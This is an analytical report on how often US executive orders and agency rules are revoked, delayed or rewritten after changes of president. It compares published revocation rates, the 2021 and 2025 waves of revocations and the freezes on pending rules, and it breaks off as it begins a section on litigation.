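# Reversals of US Technology Regulation After Elections: How Often They Happen and How Well They Are Forecast

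## What counts as a reversal and what a base rate measures

Executive orders, regulations and laws passed by Congress all stay in force when a new US president takes office. A new administration that wants to undo a predecessor's policy has to act, and how much work that takes depends mostly on which of these legal forms the policy took. Incoming presidents usually try, especially when they belong to a different party from their predecessor.

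How often past presidents undid similar policies helps predict whether a given policy will outlast an election. Published estimates of that rate differ widely, usually because they use different definitions of undoing a policy or different standards for which past policies are similar enough to count.

### The instruments, from easiest to hardest to undo

An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch, the departments and agencies that carry out federal law. Its legal force comes either from the Constitution or from a power that Congress has delegated. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a report from the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress, explains that an order has no expiry date by default. It lasts until a court strikes it down or someone modifies or revokes it, and the president can modify or revoke it alone,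 for any reason, by signing another order. The CRS report *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions* (2024) describes a series of such reversals. In April 1992, George H. W. Bush required federal contractors to tell their employees that they did not have to join a union. Bill Clinton cancelled that order in 1993, George W. Bush cancelled Clinton's in 2001, and Barack Obama cancelled Bush's in 2009, each within a month of his inauguration.

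Congress can also cancel an order that rests on power Congress delegated to the president, rather than on power the Constitution gives to the president alone. It seldom does, because a president who likes the order can veto the bill. Congress's more useful power is to make an order last by writing it into a statute, as it did with a series of sanctions orders against Russia. A president who wants to end those sanctions must now follow the statute's procedure.

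A presidential memorandum serves the same purpose as an executive order. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel holds that a directive's title doesn't change its legal effect, so a later president can cancel a memorandum as easily as an order. But memoranda are harder to count, because most executive orders must appear in the Federal Register, the government's daily gazette, while many memoranda need not. In Good Authority's *Executive orders and their cousins*, the political scientist Andrew Rudalevige recalls that Obama answered complaints about rule by decree by pointing out how few executive orders he had signed, although his use of memoranda had risen to make up the difference. A revocation rate for executive orders therefore omits policies set by memorandum.

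Agency guidance explains how an agency interprets a statute or regulation, or how it plans to enforce one, and creates no new legal duties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Transitions* (2024), an agency can normally withdraw guidance without consulting the public, unless a statute requires it to. A new administration needs little more than an agency head who is willing to withdraw the guidance.

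An agency rule, or regulation, has the force of law, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 treats repealing one as rulemaking. The agency has to publish a proposal, take public comments, answer the significant ones and publish a final repeal, which usually cannot take effect for another 30 days. This process takes months or years, and opponents can then sue. *Agency Rescissions of Legislative Rules* (Bowers and Sheffner, 2021) explains that courts require the agency to say why it is leaving the old policy, show that the new one fits the statute and has good reasons behind it, address any earlier factual findings that conflict with the new policy, and weigh the interests of people who relied on the old rule. The agency must believe the new policy is better but does not have to prove it.

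How easily a new administration can reverse a rule depends on how far the rule has got by Inauguration Day. It can generally withdraw a rule that has not yet been published, and every president from Ronald Reagan to Joe Biden who took over from the other party began by freezing pending rules. Once a rule is published, courts treat even delaying its effective date as an amendment, which generally requires the full rulemaking procedure. Congress can cancel a recent rule under the Congressional Review Act, a 1996 law that requires only simple majorities and the president's signature.

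When an agency finds "good cause" to skip public comment, it can issue an interim final rule, which takes effect at once and collects comments afterwards. Courts have long limited this exception to something like emergencies. *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration* (Hart-Curran and Kranz, 2026) describes an administration that regularly uses it, and several related exceptions, to deregulate. The paper cites a count by the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, in which about 31% of the final rules from January 20 to July 31, 2025 skipped notice and comment. That share covers final rules of every kind, not just repeals. The paper's point about timing is more relevant to reversals, because a repeal that takes effect immediately can change what companies do before any judge reviews it. In 2026 a federal district court threw out parts of a Justice Department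 rule on immigration appeals because the exceptions did not cover them, and the government has appealed.

Past reversal rates for rules also reflect who was running the agencies. Congress gave commissioners at agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices competition and consumer protection, staggered seven-year terms and let presidents dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. A new president could therefore inherit commissioners who disagreed with him and had years left to serve. On June 29, 2026, in Trump v. Slaughter, the Supreme Court struck down that protection by six votes to three. DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) takes the ruling to cover the heads of most independent agencies, except the Federal Reserve, and advises companies to plan for less continuity between administrations.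 The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* reads the ruling more narrowly, as deciding only the FTC's case, though it considers similar protections at dozens of other agencies legally doubtful. On either reading, the historical record for independent agencies comes from a period when presidents had less control over them than the next president is likely to have, so past reversal rates may well be too low for forecasting.

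Repealing a statute requires a new statute, which both chambers must pass and the president must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. In 2017 Republicans held the White House and both chambers and still failed to repeal the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law. Repeal is even harder under divided government. NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026) reports that the November midterms produced a divided government.

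### Formal and practical reversal

This ranking concerns the text of policies. A formal reversal cancels that text, while a practical reversal stops the policy's effects, and either can happen without the other.

In February 1981 Reagan revoked an order in which Jimmy Carter had told agencies to consider the economic impact of certain rules. Reagan's own order made agencies continue this analysis under a stricter standard, telling them to regulate only where the benefits to society outweighed the costs. A list of revocations would still count this as one party undoing the other's work. Clinton replaced Reagan's order in 1993 but kept many of its basic features, and his order still applied to most agencies in 2024.

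With the AI Diffusion Rule, by contrast, enforcement policy changed before the text did. The Commerce Department's export control bureau issued the rule in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, to set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and to control exports of some AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In May 2025, under Trump, the bureau announced that it would not enforce the rule, but the text stayed in the regulations, as Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule and Issues Guidance on Huawei ICs* noted at the time. Formal rescission came only on November 19, 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that it removed most of the rule but kept some pieces, including a license exception for chip manufacturing. A forecaster who predicted that the Trump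 administration would reverse the rule in 2025 would have been right about enforcement but wrong about the text. Forecasting questions settle such cases with resolution criteria, the written conditions that decide whether the answer counts as yes or no.

An administration can also decline to enforce a statute, so statutes are less safe from reversal than their place at the end of the ranking suggests. Rudalevige notes that Trump has signed orders telling agencies not to enforce existing laws, including the one banning TikTok. Congress can bar an agency from spending money to enforce a rule, typically for one fiscal year at a time, which leaves the rule legally in effect but unenforced. A policy can also have little effect even though its text is unchanged. Obama's January 2009 order to close the Guantánamo Bay detention facility, for example, did not close it.

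Formal reversals are easier to count because the Federal Register usually has a dated document for each one. Identifying practical reversals takes judgment, and two careful people may date the same one a year apart. A count of formal reversals will include Carter's order, even though its substance survived, and will omit the Diffusion Rule for the eighteen months in which the government ignored it.

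### Base rates and reference classes

A base rate is how often an event has happened among comparable past cases, such as the share of orders revoked over a given period. The cases chosen as comparable are called the reference class, and the base rate can depend heavily on which cases are chosen.

Suppose that presidents have issued 1,000 executive orders, 100 of them by the president who has just left office. Of those 100, 40 were contested, meaning that the other party had openly opposed them before the election. The new president belongs to that party. In his first year he revokes 25 orders, of which 20 are his predecessor's (18 of them contested) and 5 are older. By the end of his four-year term he has revoked 40, of which 30 are his predecessor's (24 of them contested). Thirty years later, after several more presidents, 50 of the predecessor's 100 orders have been revoked, including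 32 of the 40 contested ones. By then, 350 of the 900 older orders have also been revoked, most of them before the new president took office.

| Orders counted | Revoked in the first year | Revoked within the term | Revoked by any president, thirty years on |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 ever issued | 25 (2.5%) | 40 (4%) | 400 (40%) |
| The last president's 100 | 20 (20%) | 30 (30%) | 50 (50%) |
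| The 40 contested orders | 18 (45%) | 24 (60%) | 32 (80%) |

All nine figures are correct, and they range from 2.5% to 80%. A forecast of whether the new president will revoke a particular contested order in his first year should start from 18 out of 40, or 45%. The 2.5% is low because its denominator includes many orders that earlier presidents had already revoked or that nobody would bother to attack. The 80% is high because it counts revocations over thirty years instead of one.

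Counting all orders ever issued is a worse idea in practice than in the example. The official numbering had reached 14,317 by July 2025, but it starts arbitrarily with an 1862 order of Lincoln's, and Rudalevige reports that scholars think good records are missing for tens of thousands more. Many of the numbered orders were housekeeping. Until the 1970s, for example, a president had to sign one whenever a federal employee was to stay past the mandatory retirement age. Even among recent orders, a count gives the same weight to those that take effect immediately, those that only call for further planning, and those that agencies never carry out.

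Real data on agency rules show the same effect. Brookings' *Regulatory delay across administrations* counted 470 economically significant rules from Obama's last year and found that Trump delayed 33 of them, or 7%, in 2017. He delayed 26 (20%) of the 130 "midnight rules" that came out between December 1 and Inauguration Day, but only 7 (about 2%) of the other 340. The overall 7% therefore describes neither group well. A delay is also a weaker event than a repeal, so none of these figures gives the chance that a rule will be repealed.

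Narrowing the reference class makes the cases more relevant to the question but makes the rate harder to estimate. With 40 orders, a single decision moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points. Researchers also need to decide which orders count as contested before they know the outcomes. If they call an order contested because a later president revoked it, they will find that presidents revoke nearly all contested orders because of how they chose the orders. The decisions on 40 orders under one president are not independent, because the same few people make all of them.

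Reversal rates are comparable only when they cover equal lengths of time. Trump's second term began in January 2025, so by December 2026 it has a first-year rate, but it is too early to calculate a four-year rate, and its tally so far should not be compared with the tally for Biden's full term. Counting reversals with no time limit also distorts comparisons, because an order from 1995 has had thirty years to be cancelled and an order from 2024 has had two.

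For federal policy, the closest precedents are the changes of presidential party since 1993, and there are only six: 1993, 2001, 2009, 2017, 2021 and 2025. Executive orders provide a longer series, but it includes decades when presidents used them differently. Neither set of precedents covers state law, which a new president cannot revoke. Every new president since 1993 has taken over from the other party, and the last handover within a party was from Reagan to George H. W. Bush in 1989. The six cases therefore cannot test Brookings' plausible suggestion that a successor from the same party has less reason to delay the old rules.

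## How often presidents revoke earlier executive orders

Reversals of executive orders are better documented than reversals of other kinds of policy, because the government keeps disposition tables showing which later order amended, superseded or revoked an earlier one. The National Archives maintained these tables through the Obama administration, and the Federal Register has done so for every order since, according to the National Archives' *Administration of Donald J. Trump (2017-2021)*. Most published revocation rates are based on these tables.

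Lowande and Poznansky (2024), in *Executive action that lasts*, used the tables to trace nearly 6,500 orders issued between 1937, when the records become reliable, and January 2021. They caution in their appendix that no rule obliges a president to use a particular word, so one may "revoke" an order where another would "supersede" or "nullify" it, with the same result. For *Between Two Fires*, a study of how presidents change earlier orders, the political scientist Sharece Thrower read the superseding orders and found that 39% changed nothing of substance, for example because they only extended a deadline. Of the remainder, 45% cancelled the older order completely and 55% amended it. Ignoring supersessions therefore misses some real cancellations, while counting all of them includes many orders that changed nothing of substance.

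### Why the published rates run from 12% to 33%

The lowest figure, 12%, comes from James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee's *Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders* (Good Authority, January 2017). They found that later presidents had revoked or superseded 508 of the 4,244 orders signed by presidents from Truman to Obama. Lowande and Poznansky excluded ceremonial orders, such as those that create medals or close offices for a holiday, and found that presidents had revoked 26% of the rest.

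Thrower found that presidents revoked 31% of executive orders from 1949 to 2013, amended 21% and superseded 9%. These shares add up to more than the 50% that changed in any way because one president may amend an order that another later revokes. For her statistical tests, Thrower used the 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013 and found that presidents had revoked 972 of them, or 33%.

| Orders covered | What counts | Number | Rate |
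|---|---|---|---|
| Truman to Obama | A later president revoked or superseded the order | 508 of 4,244 | 12% |
| 1937 to January 2021, non-ceremonial | Any president revoked it, including the one who signed it | about 1,600 revocations in all | 26% |
| 1949 to 2013 | Any president revoked it | not given | 31% |
| 1955 to 2013, non-ceremonial | Any president revoked it, or superseded it in a way that cancelled it | 972 of 2,951 | 33% |

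Most of the gap between 12% and 26% comes from two differences in what the researchers counted. Pfiffner and Lee counted only reversals by successors, whereas 29% of the revocations in Lowande and Poznansky's data were by the president who had signed the order. In 2017, for example, Trump replaced his first travel ban with a new version after less than six weeks.

Pfiffner and Lee also seem to have left out Reagan's Executive Order 12553 of 1986, which revoked more than 360 old orders at once. Their highest count for any president is 64, for George W. Bush, so Reagan's 360 cannot be in their total. Rough arithmetic supports this explanation. Of the roughly 1,600 revocations in Lowande and Poznansky's data, about 460 were presidents revoking their own orders and 360 came from Reagan's order. The remaining 780 are 12% of 6,500.

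Much of the gap between 26% and 31% comes from the years each study covers. Presidents signed about 3,600 orders between 1949 and 2013, according to Pew Research Center's *Trump has already issued more executive orders in his second term* (2025), so Thrower's 31% works out to about 1,100 revocations. The other years in Lowande and Poznansky's study account for the remaining 2,900 orders and about 500 revocations, a rate of roughly 17%. Nearly nine in ten of those 2,900 orders date from Franklin Roosevelt's presidency or Truman's first term, when many orders set aside land or moved military assets. Later presidents have seldom revoked such orders.

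Reagan's 1986 order can distort these totals because it accounts for about 23% of the revocations in the data set Thrower first assembled. It revoked 360 orders that the White House described as obsolete or inactive. The order set a record, drew newspaper coverage and suited an administration that was promoting deregulation, but it reversed very little policy. Lowande and Poznansky conclude that a president can revoke many orders at once without changing policy much.

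All four percentages in the table are lifetime rates, so they reveal little about the risk in any particular year. In *Between Two Fires*, the average chance that a president would revoke a given order in a given year was 1.1%. At that rate, an order would have a 28% chance of being revoked within thirty years, in line with the lifetime figures. But the risk seems to be higher early on. Lowande and Poznansky found that presidents revoked 11% of orders in the term after the one in which the orders were signed, more than twice what 1.1% a year would produce over four years.

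### How much a change of party matters

Pfiffner and Lee expected presidents to reverse more orders when they succeeded a president of the other party, but found almost no difference. The average was 7.8 after a change of party and 7.1 after a succession within the same party. Their article prints both numbers as percentages, but they are almost certainly orders per year, because the article's averages for individual presidents run from 5.5 a year for Clinton to 10.3 for Kennedy. The 508 reversals over the nearly 72 years from Truman's arrival to Obama's departure also come to about seven a year.

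They also found that new presidents reversed few orders in their first weeks. Of the 508 reversals, 5% came in a president's first 30 days and 14% in the first 60. Nine of the twelve presidents reversed three orders or fewer in their first 30 days, and Obama reversed the most, with eight. Reagan reversed the most in the first 60 days, with 22.

Lowande and Poznansky did find an effect of party, largely because they asked a different question. Pfiffner and Lee sorted presidents by how they had come to office and counted everything each one reversed, including orders from decades before. If George H. W. Bush cancelled one of Carter's orders, they would count it as a reversal after a same-party succession, because Bush had followed Reagan. Lowande and Poznansky instead followed each order into the next presidential term and estimated how its chance of revocation varied with the next president's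 party, controlling for factors such as war, inflation and whether the order concerned foreign policy.

An order was about 4.5 percentage points more likely to be revoked in that next term if the new president came from the other party. It was about 3 points more likely to be revoked if the president had signed it while his own party controlled Congress, perhaps because such orders tend to be less moderate. The 4.5-point effect is large relative to the 11% average, and it puts the revocation rate after a change of party at very roughly 13% to 15%. About 85% of orders therefore got through their first change of party without being formally revoked.

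In the same data, presidents of the signer's own party made most revocations, counting the 29% that signers made themselves. This is consistent with the party effect because so many revocations are routine. For example, in February 2017 Trump signed an order on who would run the Justice Department if its leaders were absent, and seven weeks later he replaced it with another.

Presidents reverse each other's orders much more often on the few policies where the parties really disagree. Pfiffner and Lee trace the rules on government secrecy from Nixon onwards. Carter replaced Nixon's order with one meant to make more documents public, Reagan replaced Carter's with one meant to tighten secrecy, and Clinton revoked Reagan's. George W. Bush then signed an order that gave presidents more control over the release of records, and Obama revoked it shortly after his inauguration.

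Presidents have reversed the Mexico City policy even more regularly. The policy denies US aid to foreign organizations that provide abortions, and the new president reversed it at all five changes of party from 1993 to 2021. That rate is far above 12%, but the executive order counts leave these reversals out because presidents have mostly made them by memorandum.

Lowande and Poznansky were mainly interested in another property of orders, which they call outcome immutability. An order has this property if revoking it would not undo its effects, as when a president sells land, releases secret documents or assigns assets to a particular use. For example, one order set aside desert near Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada for target practice, which left the land unfit for most other uses.

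The researchers classified 63% of the orders automatically, by searching the titles for certain phrases, and read the rest without knowing who had signed them or when. When they independently classified the same 200 orders, they agreed on about 89%. Presidents had revoked 21% of the orders with hard-to-undo outcomes and 30% of the others. With political conditions held constant, orders with hard-to-undo outcomes were 6.6 percentage points less likely to be revoked in the next term.

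The party of the next president seemed to matter mainly for orders whose effects could still be stopped. The evidence for this difference is weak because the estimate for hard-to-undo orders is too uncertain to show whether a change of party raises or lowers their risk of being revoked. The paper suggests that a new president may still enjoy cancelling a rival's order when doing so has no practical effect.

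Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke?*, studied the politics of revocation using survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that estimates the risk that an order will end in each year, given that it has lasted until then. The method can handle orders that are still in force when the study ends. The results supported her theory that an order's lifespan depends on both how it came about and the politics it later faces.

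When Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis, they found errors in the data, including 65 revocations credited to the wrong president because the presidency had changed hands mid-year. The corrected data gave broadly similar results, but the estimates for most political variables could be positive, negative or insignificant depending on which control variables the model included. The most robust finding was that presidents were more likely to revoke the orders of predecessors they disagreed with.

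Thrower's *Between Two Fires* jointly estimates the yearly probabilities that a president will amend or revoke an order. The odds of revocation were 86% lower when the other party controlled Congress than under unified government, and 83% lower when 46% of the public disapproved of the president than when 28% did. The odds of amendment, which usually changes an order less, did not depend on either factor.

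Thrower's results suggest that Trump will revoke fewer executive orders once the new Democratic Congress meets in January 2027. The direction of that prediction deserves more trust than its size, because the estimates in her earlier work varied considerably with the choice of control variables.

### The jump after 2020

The long record gave no reason to expect the number of revocations in 2025. The table below shows how many of the immediate predecessor's orders each new president revoked in the first year. The figures for 2001, 2009 and 2017 come from Thrower, and the totals for orders signed come from Pew Research Center.

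| New president | Predecessor's orders | Revoked in first year | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 364 (Clinton) | 25 | 7% |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 291 (George W. Bush) | 9 | 3% |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 276 (Obama) | 11 | 4% |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | 220 (Trump) | 37 to 62 | 17% to 28% |
| Donald Trump, 2025 | 162 (Biden) | 104 | 64% |

The early percentages are small partly because Clinton, Bush and Obama each served two terms and left more orders behind, but this explains little of the jump. Even if all the orders revoked in those three years had come from the predecessor's second term, the revocation rates for second-term orders would have been 15%, 8% and 9%.

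Trump's figure for 2017 is especially low given his campaign promise to cancel every unconstitutional executive action of Obama's. Thrower and her co-authors later compared his first year with those of his recent predecessors. They found that he signed about as many orders as those presidents had, and that a modest share of his orders revoked or amended earlier ones, according to Vanderbilt University's *Study: Continuity, not change, marked President Trump's first year*.

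Published counts of the orders Biden revoked in his first months differ. Early in 2021, the statistics news site FiveThirtyEight reported in *Why Revoking Trump's Executive Orders Isn't Enough To Undo Their Effects* that he had revoked 31 of Trump's 220 orders, or 14%. *Biden in Action*, from the American Presidency Project, an archive of presidential documents at the University of California, Santa Barbara, gives a total of 76 for his first 100 days. Quartz's *Biden's first 100 days had more executive orders*, which draws on the same archive, gives over 60, compared with 14 for Trump in the same period of 2017.

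The counts differ in what they include. The archive's figure of 76 covers every earlier order that Biden revoked, amended, suspended or reinstated, whether by executive order, memorandum or proclamation. FiveThirtyEight counted only the Trump executive orders that Biden cancelled with executive orders of his own.

None of these figures is the number of Trump's orders that Biden revoked in his first year, but that number must be between 37 and 62. By the end of 2021, Biden had revoked 37 of the 137 orders Trump signed between January 2017 and December 2019. By the time Trump returned to office, 72 of his 220 first-term orders were no longer in force, but Trump had cancelled five of those himself and Biden cancelled another five after 2021. Biden therefore revoked between 17% and 28% of Trump's first-term orders in his first year, two to nine times the rates for the three presidents before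 him.

Biden also revoked orders in batches. On February 24, 2021, he cancelled a group of Trump's orders and memoranda, including one that tried to cut funding from cities Trump considered "anarchist", according to WHYY's *Biden revokes Trump orders on 'anarchist' cities and more* (2021). Of the 42 orders Biden signed in his first 100 days, 21 were meant to undo Trump administration actions, according to Ballotpedia's *Summary of Trump's first term executive orders on the administrative state* (2024).

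### Orders 14148 and 14236

Trump did the same on a much larger scale in January 2025. Hours after his inauguration, he signed an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's directives. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) lists 67 executive orders and 11 presidential memoranda, though news reports have sometimes treated all 78 as executive orders. The Standard's *Trump's executive orders*, an AFP report, also gives 67 as the number of executive orders. On his first day, Trump therefore revoked 41% of the executive orders Biden had signed in four years, a larger share than Biden revoked of Trump's in all of 2021.

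The list mixes major policies with minor administrative matters. It includes Biden's main orders on climate, racial equity, immigration and AI. It also includes six orders and six memoranda, all dated January 3, 2025, that set out who would run an agency or office if its leaders were absent. The orders covered agencies such as the Treasury, and the memoranda covered smaller offices.

Some of the other orders had little remaining effect. One set up a Covid testing board in January 2021, another ended the vaccination requirement for federal workers in 2023, and a third only amended another order on the list. The count of 67 therefore overstates how much policy changed that day. But many of the 67 were active policies that Republicans had campaigned against, so the revocation only partly resembles Reagan's 1986 order.

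Order 14148 also gave the heads of Trump's domestic and economic policy councils 45 days to review what agencies had done under the cancelled orders and to propose further cancellations and replacements. His national security adviser had 45 days to review Biden's national security memoranda, which are directives on defense, intelligence and foreign policy.

A second list of revoked actions followed on March 14, in the White House's *Executive Order 14236* (2025). Only six of its 18 items are executive orders, one of which had raised the minimum wage for federal contractors. The others are memoranda and determinations, including five findings under the Defense Production Act that supported domestic production of goods like heat pumps and infant formula. A White House *Fact Sheet* presented the list as a promise kept and quoted Trump's boast that "I can undo almost everything Biden did".

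Together the two lists revoked 73 of Biden's 162 executive orders, or 45%, in under eight weeks. By the first anniversary of the inauguration, the total had reached 104, according to The Washington Times (2026). The newspaper gives this as 62%, but 104 of 162 is 64%, so one of its numbers must be slightly off.

The official texts support most of the 104 revocations. The two lists account for 73, and Trump revoked other orders singly or in small groups. On January 24, 2025, for example, an order against federal funding of abortion revoked two of Biden's orders on reproductive health care. The remaining 29 or so come from the newspaper's count, which might change by a few if someone compared it line by line with the disposition tables.

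That appears to be the latest published tally, although it is nearly eleven months old. Presidents seldom restore an order they have revoked, so the share for December 2026 is very unlikely to be lower than it was in January. It may not be much higher either, since most of the obvious targets were revoked in the first weeks.

Many of the orders absent from the two lists are of kinds that usually survive, such as Biden's sanctions on Russia and Belarus, his cybersecurity order and his annual adjustments to federal pay. Lowande and Poznansky's method classifies most sanctions orders as hard to undo, and Trump revoked only one sanctions program on his first day, which targeted people who undermined peace in the West Bank.

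Trump also revoked orders much older than his immediate predecessor's, which the 64% leaves out. The *Rescinded Order Tracker* from Littler, an employment law firm, shows that on January 21 he revoked Lyndon Johnson's 1965 order on equal employment opportunity, which had lasted through eight changes of party in the White House, and Clinton's 1994 order on environmental justice. In their 2024 article, Lowande and Poznansky had used Clinton's environmental justice office as an example of a policy that two hostile Republican presidents had left in place. An order's long survival is now weaker evidence that it will last.

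### A lasting change or the conduct of one president

The share of a predecessor's executive orders that a new president revoked in the first year rose from 4% in 2017 to at least 17% in 2021 and 64% in 2025. Some of this increase could be permanent, but it could also have a lot to do with Trump.

The best reason to expect the rise in revocations to last is that it began under Biden and continued under Trump, with each setting a record and Trump following Biden's method. Revoking an order takes staff time and normally involves consulting the agencies that carry it out. Trump avoided most of that work in Order 14148 by cancelling 78 directives at once and leaving the review until afterwards, and any new president with a transition team can do the same.

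Presidents have also changed the mix of orders they sign, but this can explain only a small part of the rise in the revocation rate. Until the early 1950s, more than half of all orders directly disposed of government property or personnel, and since Reagan the share has been about one in five. Historically, 21% of such orders have been revoked, compared with 30% of others, so the shift would raise the overall lifetime revocation rate by about three percentage points.

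The 2025 figure may reflect Trump in particular, because it is more than twice the highest possible figure for Biden. Axios' *How Trump's ruthless first year erased the Biden presidency* (2026) describes Trump as treating Biden's whole term as illegitimate, which goes further than disliking its policies. Trump also had personal grievances, since the Justice Department had prosecuted him while Biden was in office. Others see ordinary politics. The strategist John Feehery told The Washington Times that he would not call it personal and that Trump was changing direction after what Feehery considered a very bad administration.

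Trump's first term is evidence against explanations based on his temperament alone. He had promised to purge Obama's orders but revoked only 11 of them in 2017. The most likely reasons for the change by 2025 are better preparation and the example Biden set by revoking Trump's orders in 2021. This kind of retaliation could continue after Trump leaves office.

But the pattern might not have started without Trump. In each of the last three changes of party, either Trump was revoking orders or his own were being revoked. Biden's unusually high rate in 2021 may reflect how strongly Democrats objected to Trump's orders. The last change of party that did not involve Trump was in 2009, so it is unclear from the record whether presidents in general now behave differently or the pattern is a reaction to him.

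A Democratic victory in 2028 would provide the next evidence on whether 2025 was an exception. If the new president revoked half or more of Trump's second-term orders in the first year, 2025 would be hard to call an exception, because a president of a different party and temperament would have done much the same. A rate of 15% to 30% would suggest that Biden's level had become normal and that Trump's was extreme. A rate below 10% would mean that the old pattern had returned, and the twelve years from 2017 would look like a temporary departure from it.

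The share of Trump's orders that the next president revokes will be more informative than the number, because Trump is signing far more orders in his second term. Pew Research Center counted 221 by mid-December 2025, one more than in his entire first term. A successor would revoke about 9 of those 221 at the 2017 rate of 4%, about 38 at Biden's minimum of 17%, and about 140 at the 2025 rate. Since Trump's total will be larger by 2029, a new president could revoke more orders than Biden did in 2021 while revoking a smaller share.

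A Democratic win in 2028 would be a good test with one flaw, since the orders at risk of revocation would again be Trump's. If a Republican wins, the party in power won't change, and the question will stay open for another four years. In either case, the earliest possible change of party between two presidents other than Trump is in January 2033.

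## How agency rules are delayed, rewritten or struck down

A president can revoke an executive order with a signature but cannot do the same to a published agency rule, so a new administration has to deal with its predecessor's rules more or less one at a time. Its options for each rule depend on whether the agency had published it by Inauguration Day, whether it has taken effect and whether anyone is suing over it.

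### The first-day freeze

When the presidency changes party, the new administration freezes rulemaking through a memorandum to the agencies, usually from the White House chief of staff. According to Ballotpedia's *Midnight rulemaking*, which draws on work by the law professor Jack Beermann, these memoranda usually require agencies to stop sending new rules to the Federal Register, withdraw those still awaiting publication and suspend the effective dates of recently published rules.

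Within hours of the 2001 inauguration, George W. Bush's chief of staff sent agencies a memorandum freezing pending rules. He could only ask independent agencies to comply voluntarily. Since Trump v. Slaughter, presidents have had more power over at least some of those agencies, so the next freeze may well cover more rules.

A new administration can stop unfinished rules in a day, and this seldom fails. Davis Noll and Revesz (2019), in *Regulation in Transition*, call it an effective way to discard proposals. Since July 2022, an administration that wants to withdraw a finished rule without notice and comment has had to do so before the Office of the Federal Register posts it for public inspection, which happens shortly before publication. That limit comes from Humane Society of the United States v. Department of Agriculture, in which the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,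 held that the department needed notice and comment to withdraw a rule against injuring show horses to change their gait. The department had withdrawn the rule in January 2017, after the office posted it but before publication.

The ruling affects few rules. Febrizio (2022), in *Quantifying the Effects of Humane Society v. Department of Agriculture*, counted the documents that new administrations withdrew after posting but before publication. Trump's withdrew 42 in 2017, including 14 final rules, and Biden's withdrew 18 in 2021, including 3 final rules. At least seven of those 17 final rules were "significant" under the executive order on White House review. By comparison, outgoing administrations publish hundreds of rules between the election and the inauguration.

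### Postponed dates

A published rule often has an effective date, when it enters the Code of Federal Regulations, and a compliance date, which can be years later, when companies have to start obeying it. For rules that have not yet taken effect, freeze memoranda usually suggest postponing the effective date by 60 days. Agencies then use the 60 days to prepare a longer delay or a repeal.

Longer delays are more likely to fail in court. Reagan's agencies delayed as many as 119 rules, some of them indefinitely, and courts held that delaying a rule indefinitely amounts to revoking it and requires the same procedure. Later presidents generally limited delays to 60 days until 2017, when Trump's agencies began suspending rules that had already taken effect but whose compliance dates had not yet arrived. Within six months, the D.C. Circuit struck down the Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA)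 suspension of methane limits for the oil and gas industry, and other courts rejected similar delays later that year.

Biden's agencies were more careful. According to *Presidential Transitions: The New Rules* (Davis Noll and Revesz, 2022), they mostly either invited comments, though often after the delay had begun, or used a provision that lets an agency postpone a rule's effective date while a court reviews it. They avoided the early defeats of 2017, but in 2022 a federal judge in Texas struck down the Labor Department's delay of a Trump rule on independent contractors. The department had allowed 19 days for comment on the delay.

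An administration may gain from delaying a rule even if it eventually loses in court, because a rule is harder to repeal once companies have adapted to it. If they have already bought equipment to comply, a repeal gives up the rule's benefits without recovering those costs. A statute also forbids the Energy Department to weaken an energy efficiency standard once it is in force. A third of the rules that Trump's agencies postponed twice in early 2017 were such standards.

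Two sets of counts show how often new presidents delay rules. Thrower's, published by Brookings, covers economically significant rules from a president's last year and follows them through the successor's first year. Febrizio and Liu (2021), in *The Frequency of Regulatory Suspensions in the 21st Century*, searched the Federal Register for delays of any final rule between January 20 and April 30.

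| New president | Economically significant last-year rules delayed | Midnight rules among them delayed | Delays of all rules, January 20 to April 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush, 2001 | 44 of 308 (14%) | 34 of 88 (39%) | 87 |
| Barack Obama, 2009 | 9 of 418 (2%) | 6 of 114 (5%) | 27 |
| Donald Trump, 2017 | 33 of 470 (7%) | 26 of 130 (20%) | 107 |
| Joe Biden, 2021 | not covered | not covered | 43 |

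Brookings gives the share of Clinton's midnight rules that Bush delayed in 2001 as 26%, but 34 of 88 is 39%. Someone most likely divided 34 by 130, the number of midnight rules Obama issued, which gives 26%. The counts look sound, since 88 midnight rules would be 29% of the rules Clinton issued in his last year, close to 27% for Bush and 28% for Obama. If the 26% were right and the 34 wrong, Bush would have delayed 23 midnight rules, only about half of all the rules he delayed, compared with two-thirds for Obama and four-fifths for Trump.

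Rules that came out before December of a president's last year were rarely delayed. Excluding midnight rules, agencies delayed 10 of 220 rules in 2001 (5%), 3 of 304 in 2009 (1%) and 7 of 340 in 2017 (2%).

Bush delayed a much larger share of rules than Trump in Thrower's counts, while Trump delayed more in Febrizio and Liu's. But a single EPA document in 2017 postponed 30 rules, and counting it as one delay would reduce Trump's total to 78, below Bush's 87.

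Obama delayed rules least in every count. In Febrizio and Liu's count, the two Republican presidents made 194 delays and the two Democrats made 70, and the gap remains after allowing for the number of midnight rules each president inherited. Republicans may delay more because they more often want less regulation, which a delay provides immediately. But four presidents are too few to separate the effect of party from that of circumstances. Obama, for example, took office in a recession with large majorities in Congress, and may have preferred to spend his effort on legislation.

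Thrower also found that most delays came while the agency had no permanent head (67% under Bush, 88% under Obama and 97% under Trump). She suggests that agencies without leaders need more time to carry out a rule. However, a freeze causes most of its delays in the first weeks, when few new agency heads are in place, so these percentages would be about as high even if vacancies had no effect.

### Pausing or abandoning a lawsuit

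A new administration also takes over the defense of its predecessor's rules in court. The share of rules challenged varies by agency, and the legal blog Notice & Comment reports that opponents challenged 76% of the EPA's major rules but 18% of those from the Department of Health and Human Services.

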